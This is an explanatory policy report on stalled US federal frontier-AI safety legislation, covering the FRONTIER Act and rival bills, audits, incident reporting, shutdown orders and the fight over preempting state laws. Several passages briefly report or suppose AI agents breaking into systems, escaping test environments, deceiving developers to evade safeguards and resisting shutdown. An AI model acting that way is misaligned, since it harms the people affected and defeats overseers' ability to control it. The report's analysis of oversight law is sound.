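# Why AI safety legislation has stalled in the United States, and what voluntary arrangements do in its place

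## What does it mean to say that AI safety policy has stalled in Washington?

AI safety legislation requires the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence systems to look for severe dangers in them and disclose what they find. Stronger versions also let a public authority order the companies to stop. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such federal law, though members of Congress have introduced many bills. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements, the best known being the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Several states have passed binding laws of their own.

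Congress spent the year drafting bills, moving them through committee and negotiating, so "stall", the word people often use for this situation, is a loose description. To define it in a way that can be checked, one has to know whom the bills cover, what they would require, and how a bill becomes law.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

The bills are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks.

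Performing 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take about 3,200 years on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about four months on 10,000 such chips. California's frontier AI statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the same threshold, as does an earlier federal bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the threshold is set this high to cover frontier systems without covering routine commercial AI.

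A company can count the operations used in training and estimate the total before training begins, but that total is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may gain abilities that once required a model above it. The FRONTIER Act tells the responsible Commerce Department official to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold but, oddly, lets that official only raise it. Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

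The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or has started to. It classifies these developers by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The Act's heavier duties apply only to large and very large developers.

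### The duties, from weakest to strongest

One can rank the duties in these bills by how much of the decision about a model's safety they take away from the developer.

The lowest level is the published safety framework, in which the developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers write one, publish it and comply with it. The duty to comply matters most because it would let a court enforce a company's own policy, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a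 cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer would still pick its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write.

Under mandatory incident reporting, a company no longer decides whether to tell the government when something goes wrong. The same bill gives a developer 72 hours from when it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. But the definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal OpenAI test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband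 Breakfast pointed out that their bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, whereas this breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would more likely have covered this breach, because it counts any "loss of control" as an incident and exempts tests only where the model deceives its developer.

Whistleblower protection covers the incidents that a company would prefer not to report. It bars retaliation against employees who disclose dangers, and may let them sue. This duty comes and goes between drafts. Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, list it among the contents of the 269-page discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the later bill has no such section. (Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote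 both with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.)

The FRONTIER Act contains two kinds of third-party check. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to determine whether it had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. Very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised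 the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The bill tries to limit that conflict by forbidding financial ties and any payment that depends on the result.

The strongest duty is to obey a government order to restrict or stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewal would require a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The section would also limit federal power, because no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other means.

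### The path of a bill

After a member introduces a bill, the leadership refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee chair decides whether it gets a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills die in committee without anyone voting against them. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The larger draft it came from would have gone to as many as eight, so its drafters split it up. By mid-September, eleven of the pieces had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

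A bill needs only a simple majority on the House floor. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must normally vote to end debate (cloture) before the chamber can hold a simple-majority vote on the bill itself. Both chambers must pass the same text before the President can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the Senate that sits from January, which leaves the new majority four votes short of cloture and eleven short of an override.

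Congress can move a bill in weeks when enough of its leaders want to. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance an energy-permitting bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and the House sent it to the President on 1 December. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) quotes an advocacy group opposed to the bill, which complained that it had skipped the usual Senate hearings and markup.

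Sponsors of a bill without that kind of backing look for a must-pass bill to attach it to. Congress can hardly let these bills fail. They include the annual spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which has passed every year for half a century. A provision inside the NDAA needs no floor time or cloture vote of its own, and a President who dislikes it would have to veto the whole defense package to block it. However, the few people who negotiate the final text must agree to include it. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) describes three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment that got into this year's package once the last committee chairman had agreed. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed.

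Sponsors are in a hurry this month because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee.

### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

A bill that completes this path becomes a statute. Governments also have other instruments, which differ in who can enforce them and who can revoke them, though people discussing AI policy often treat them as interchangeable.

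| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can enforce it against a developer | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress with the President, or Congress alone by overriding a veto | The officials whom the statute names, through the courts | Congress, by another statute; courts can strike it down as unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency or the Justice Department | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress, by statute; courts, if the agency exceeded its power |
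| Executive order | The President | Nobody directly, unless a statute already gives the President power over the company | The President or any successor, by signature; courts can block it |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Nobody, on the strength of the promise alone | The company |

An agency needs authority from a statute to make rules, so it cannot fill the gap left by Congress on its own. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write several sets of rules within 180 days, after public notice and comment. Without the Act or something like it, Commerce has no power to write those rules.

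Presidents can issue and undo executive orders quickly. President Biden issued one on AI oversight in 2023, and President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Trump's own order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It could direct the Justice Department to sue, but it could not repeal a state law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point when he objected to the order, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

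The Accord belongs in the table's last row. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories to set dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the results. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that misses either date may face bad publicity or an annoyed White House, but the Accord carries no fine. (A regulator might pursue a company that lied to customers about its promises. That would be a case about deception, under a much older statute.)

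### Preemption, floor and ceiling

A federal statute can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law giving them 72. If the federal law doesn't mention preemption, both deadlines probably apply, since a company can satisfy both by reporting to each government within 24 hours.

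Ceiling preemption bars states from going further than the federal rule, so the state's 24-hour deadline no longer applies and the company has the federal 72 hours. Under floor preemption, the 24-hour deadline survives because it is stricter than the federal one, but the federal deadline would replace a state deadline of ten days. A moratorium bars the state from enforcing its deadline for a fixed period, even if Congress has put nothing in its place.

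As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, according to Trahan's office. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, Lau and colleagues note.

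### A test for "stalled"

AI safety policy is stalled as long as members of Congress introduce bills but none that puts safety duties on frontier developers becomes law. A single such statute would end the stall, even if it were only a few pages of the NDAA. Executive orders and the Accord would not end it, and neither would the chip provisions, which limit what companies may sell to China but don't change what developers must do about their models.

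By this test, AI safety policy is stalled as of early December 2026. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported in November that the federal proposals for audits, incident reports and shutdown powers had yet to become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package, but Trahan was still reworking the text at the start of December. Senate talks had stalled earlier. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. After a Senate hearing on 3 December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* treated guardrails as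 a matter for next year's Congress. Even that may be optimistic, since two of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered doubted that a comprehensive law would come within twelve months, and the third expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

The test is crude in that a weak federal statute would satisfy it. If that statute also barred stricter state laws, it could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, because only federal legislation has stalled. California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

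## What have the federal bills proposed, and where did each one stop?

The first detailed proposal for frontier AI in Congress was also one of the strictest. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework that would have required companies to get a license from a new independent body before developing the most sophisticated general-purpose models. They never introduced the licensing scheme as a bill.

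Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, preferred to start with discussion. He held nine closed-door forums that autumn with executives, researchers and advocates, and in May 2024 he and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation and left any safety rules to the committees. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing any such rules.

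Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to put it through a Department of Energy testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. This is milder than a licensing requirement, because developers would have to take part in the testing but wouldn't have to pass. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has stayed there.

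### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill that has drawn the most attention since then began as a discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before introducing it. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026 with a joint op-ed. Samp and colleagues report that the two representatives argued in the op-ed that an AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

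The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), opened with a title on frontier AI governance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation among its other subjects. The draft would also have extended through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, ArcaMax reported, though senators were already fighting over that law for unrelated reasons. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but doubted that it would pass soon because both sponsors were fairly junior and neither seemed to have the support of their party's leaders.

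Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the frontier part on its own as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names two more Republicans and two more Democrats as original co-sponsors. Crowell & Moring counted eleven co-sponsors in all by 18 November.

The bill has not advanced since 23 July, when it was introduced and referred to committee. On 9 September its official House history still listed only those two actions. By then Trahan had asked the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up, calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. On 16 September she and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, appealed to House leaders, according to the title of Rep. Lori Trahan's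 *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

### A developer under the FRONTIER Act

Dunmore, a company invented here to show what the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would do, is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the bill's threshold. With 40,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, training takes about 87 days.

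Dunmore becomes a frontier developer on the day training starts. Smaller projects can pass the threshold later. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the bill adds the two together.

Dunmore's obligations under the bill depend on its revenue and spending as well as its compute. Over the past 36 months, the company has had $900 million in revenue, $400 million of it in the last year, and has spent $4 billion on AI development. Both revenue and spending exceed the bill's thresholds, so Dunmore counts as a "large" developer. Because a developer must pass both thresholds, a laboratory with $4 billion from investors and no revenue would escape the framework and the audit however dangerous its model was, unless it belonged to a bigger company, whose revenue would also count.

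The duties would also start at different times:

| Duty or power | Who it applies to | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | Every frontier developer | On enactment |
| Public report on each new model | Every frontier developer | On enactment |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Large and very large developers | When Commerce opens a second channel, also due within 180 days |
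| Safety framework, compliance audit, registration | Large and very large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |
| Independent verification | Very large developers | One year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |

The government could shut down a model a year before any company had to publish a framework. That order makes some sense if the worry is a sudden emergency, but it also means that in the first year the Commerce Secretary would be using the bill's strongest power with the least information.

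#### What Dunmore files and publishes

After the first year, Dunmore may not develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement lists its names, offices and contacts and, because Dunmore is privately held, everyone who has owned 5 percent of it in the last five years. Dunmore also pays a fee to cover the cost of running the register.

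This is a little like the 2023 license, but Commerce does not decide whether Dunmore deserves to be on the register. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI.

The safety framework takes more work. Dunmore has to explain how it sets its risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, and how the results affect its decisions about releasing a model and using it internally. The framework must also cover outside assessment, the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), incident response and internal governance.

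Dunmore reviews the framework every year and can change it at any time. If the change is significant, Dunmore has 30 days to publish a justification. The new version can be weaker than the old one, as long as it still meets the minimum that Commerce sets by rule. A company that finds it is about to breach its framework could therefore rewrite it first, though it would have to justify any significant change publicly.

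Dunmore publishes a report on the model no later than the day it releases it to customers. The report covers routine matters such as languages and intended uses, but the important part is the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment and whether outsiders took part in them. Dunmore may black out trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and send Commerce the full copy. Knowingly giving a false impression in the report is a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

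The bill doesn't require this report for a model that Dunmore keeps for its own researchers, because it defines "deploying" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, Dunmore sends Commerce a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public would learn little about a model that a company used only to build the next one.

#### Who audits Dunmore

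Each year Dunmore chooses and hires an outside auditor, who needs relevant experience but no license. Dunmore must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor then decides whether Dunmore has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Dunmore has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The word "substantially" gives the auditor a lot of discretion, and how much would depend on auditing standards that hardly exist yet for AI.

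Suppose the model sells well, and two years later Dunmore's 36-month totals have passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Dunmore is now "very large" and must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to Commerce and Dunmore at the same time, so the company can't soften it first.

If the verifier recommends a fix, Dunmore has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on that plan, and everything goes to Commerce within 30 days of the original report. But this part of the bill doesn't require Dunmore to make the fix, and the verifier can't block a release. Commerce might add a duty to correct problems in its rules for verifiers, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase could just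 as easily refer to the verifiers themselves.

The bill works out the verifiers' own incentives more carefully. It requires the Commerce Department to write rules for revoking a verifier's license if a model it verified has inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems and recommend fixes. Lawsuits would put much less pressure on them, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

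#### Which incidents Dunmore reports

The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards.

If Dunmore's security staff establish at 6 p.m. on a Friday that an outsider has copied the weights, the company has until 6 p.m. on Monday to tell Commerce. If the theft puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, Dunmore has to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A report that arrives 30 days late could cost the company up to $30 million, because each day counts as a new violation.

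It is harder to tell whether Dunmore would have to report a near miss. Suppose an agent running on the model tries to break out of its test environment and Dunmore's monitoring stops it. Nobody has taken the weights or been hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so Dunmore could argue that it never lost control. The deception category applies only if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it exempts tests designed to provoke such behavior. Dunmore might reasonably decide that it has nothing to report, and Commerce would miss the kind of warning most useful before a disaster.

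An employee who disagreed could file a report through the same confidential channel, which is open to the public. Commerce must read every report from a developer but may choose whether to read reports from anyone else. The channel is for incidents, so it wouldn't suit a complaint that Dunmore was ignoring its framework. Nothing in the bill protects the employee from dismissal. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations, which seems right for violations of the framework.

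All these reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the official's work, which includes writing the rules, licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and collecting fees. The bill creates the position in one line of its definitions and has the Secretary fill it without Senate confirmation, but no section sets up an office or a staff. This is a serious omission, because the bill depends heavily on someone at Commerce reading technical reports quickly and understanding them.

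#### When the Secretary can stop the model

Suppose that Dunmore's verifier concludes the model can attack water systems without human help, and that the safeguards against this have failed. If the verifier judges the risk imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Dunmore normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when Dunmore receives it. It can halt everything, including further training and internal use, or only cut off certain users or features. By default it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Dunmore couldn't evade the order by releasing a close copy.

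Dunmore has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show Dunmore the evidence for the order. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days but can lapse sooner if the hearing ends early, so to keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings while the provisional one is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days, so the two orders together could keep the model offline for up to 135 days without renewal.

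Dunmore can challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. Dunmore can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where a judge may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who willfully violates an order risks up to ten years in prison.

The most important ambiguity in the bill is probably the word "imminent", which affects how often a Secretary could use this power. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers even a real but distant chance of mass harm, because the risk is already "present". But a judge might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and the government would then have no clear way to stop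 a release that the verifier considered inadequately protected but not immediately dangerous.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan published a new section-by-section summary of the bill. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she promised that the full text would follow.

The new version would let states keep stricter laws and would widen the reporting of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Developers that let AI systems do most of the work of building their next models, a practice called recursive self-improvement, would also have to disclose this and have it audited. The July bill covers that practice only indirectly, through the confidential summaries of internal use, so the new requirements could give outsiders their first regular view of it.

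Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte because he has not accepted the changes. The bill would then lose its Republican author. The changes have no formal standing, because the version referred to committee is still the one from July.

### The competing proposals

Several other proposals would treat Dunmore differently. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover it. At $2 an hour per chip, training the model costs about $170 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold, but Dunmore's revenue last year was $400 million, below the bill's $500 million threshold. Companies that the bill covers would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act would let the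 government act on a risk before such an incident occurs. However, a shutdown order is little use if the company has no way to carry it out, and the FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require companies to build one.

The American AI Security Act would require the government to review AI models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

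The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. No other 2026 bill comes as close to the licensing idea of 2023. One large exception allows a developer to go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed agency could let models through by default. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, which is a fair criticism of the FRONTIER Act's reliance on private verifiers.

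Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to stop AI development much earlier. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both chambers in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public, so Dunmore might have to abandon its training run halfway through.

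The difficulty with the bill is defining superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If a system had to meet all the criteria, a developer could escape the ban by removing one ability. If meeting one were enough, the ban might already cover products on sale, since an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

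Other members have published plans without a bill. In July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a SAFE AI Act that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the testing of AI models and would ban software made to bypass their safety controls. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Beyer released an outline of a separate proposal with the same name.

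Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has written a framework that would require developers to promptly report material safety and security incidents. These include dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards, loss of control over agents, and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Under the framework, Dunmore would have a much weaker case for not disclosing the agent in the test environment, because developers would have to report a dangerous capability even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

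Other bills are narrower. One from Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have NIST track how much AI systems are training and improving other AI systems at the laboratories that work with federal evaluators. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on the question. Because the bill relies on those partnerships, NIST may learn little about laboratories that decline to join one. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed letting people sue over hacking by AI agents, and Trahan has a separate liability bill. A bill from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would help people voluntarily report flaws in AI systems.

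More proposals are planned for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and just won a House seat, wants federal safety standards with verification by independent bodies, fines, and whistleblower protection.

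### Where the proposals stop

Most of the bills have stalled in committee before a markup. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July, despite Trahan's two appeals in September. The main exception is the eleven pieces of the June draft that cleared the House Science Committee, but they stalled before reaching the floor. About half of the proposals below never reached a committee because their sponsors published a framework, draft or outline without introducing a bill. The table shows where each proposal stood in early December 2026.

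| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Main duty | Last step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Licensing framework | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Get a license from an independent body | Framework published |
| May 2024 | Senate AI roadmap | Schumer (D) and three colleagues | None for developers | Roadmap published |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Take part in federal testing before release | Senate committee |
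| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Frontier safety duties within a much wider package | Discussion draft, later split into separate bills |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Maintain the ability to shut systems down | House committee |
| July 2026 | SAFE AI Act (Warner's) | Warner (D) | Testing led by NIST | Framework published |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Publish and follow a framework, accept audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders | House committees |
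| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Release no superintelligence; pause advanced development | Introduced in both chambers |
| 10 November 2026 | American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Submit models to the National Security Agency before release | House committees |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | July duties, with wider incident reporting and audits of self-improvement | Summary published |
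| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act (House version) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Not yet in bill form | Outline published |
| By November 2026 | Cantwell's AI framework | Cantwell (D) | Report safety and security incidents promptly | Framework published |
| 2026 | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | None directly; NIST tracks self-improvement | Announced by its sponsors |

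## Why has the fight over state laws held up a federal law?

Republican leaders in Washington want a federal AI law that replaces state AI laws. Many Democrats, state legislators and safety groups would rather have no federal law than lose the state laws they already have. Since 2025 each side has been able to block the other, and the FRONTIER Act has run into the same dispute.

### The moratorium and the 2025 defense bill

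In 2025 Republicans tried to ban state AI laws without putting any federal safety rules in their place. They added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use.

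Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to pass the moratorium and argued that state regulation would hold back the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, so its supporters didn't need any Democratic votes, but they couldn't keep their own party united. A compromise cut the ban to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

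*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a "clear rejection" of the moratorium. It was, but the count overstates opposition to preemption in general. If only one senator voted to keep the ban, nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it once they knew it had lost.

Republican leaders tried again within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were seeking support for adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Trump backed the idea on social media: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a "poison pill", meaning it could stop the whole bill from passing. According to Quinlan, a civil rights advocate complained that the ban had nothing to do with defense.

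Some Republicans suggested letting states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud. That wasn't enough, and the negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill, according to the news article *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

### The administration acts without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks. These funds are the part of a state's share that it doesn't need for building the networks.

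On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, a list of what it wanted Congress to put in a statute. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said states should not regulate AI development, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It also said states should not punish developers for crimes other people commit with their models. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework left room for general child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material. According to the legal forum Just Security, the main targets were state laws that impose reporting duties on frontier developers or could make them liable for catastrophes.

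The first big court test was supposed to come from Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act regulated AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it was not really a frontier safety law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that has opposed the administration on preemption since the executive order, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

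The suits may have encouraged Colorado to weaken its law, though their effect is hard to separate from that of local pressure. The rewrite of the law left the legal question unanswered.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

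### Why an order or a policy statement isn't enough

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and federal law usually comes from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges treat Congress's purpose as the "ultimate touchstone" when they decide whether a statute displaces state law. An executive order only instructs federal officials, so it leaves state laws in place unless a statute backs it.

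A formal agency rule authorized by statute can sometimes preempt state law, but the FTC has proposed a policy statement, which has less legal force. The statement would only explain how the commission interprets existing law, and a judge could interpret that law differently.

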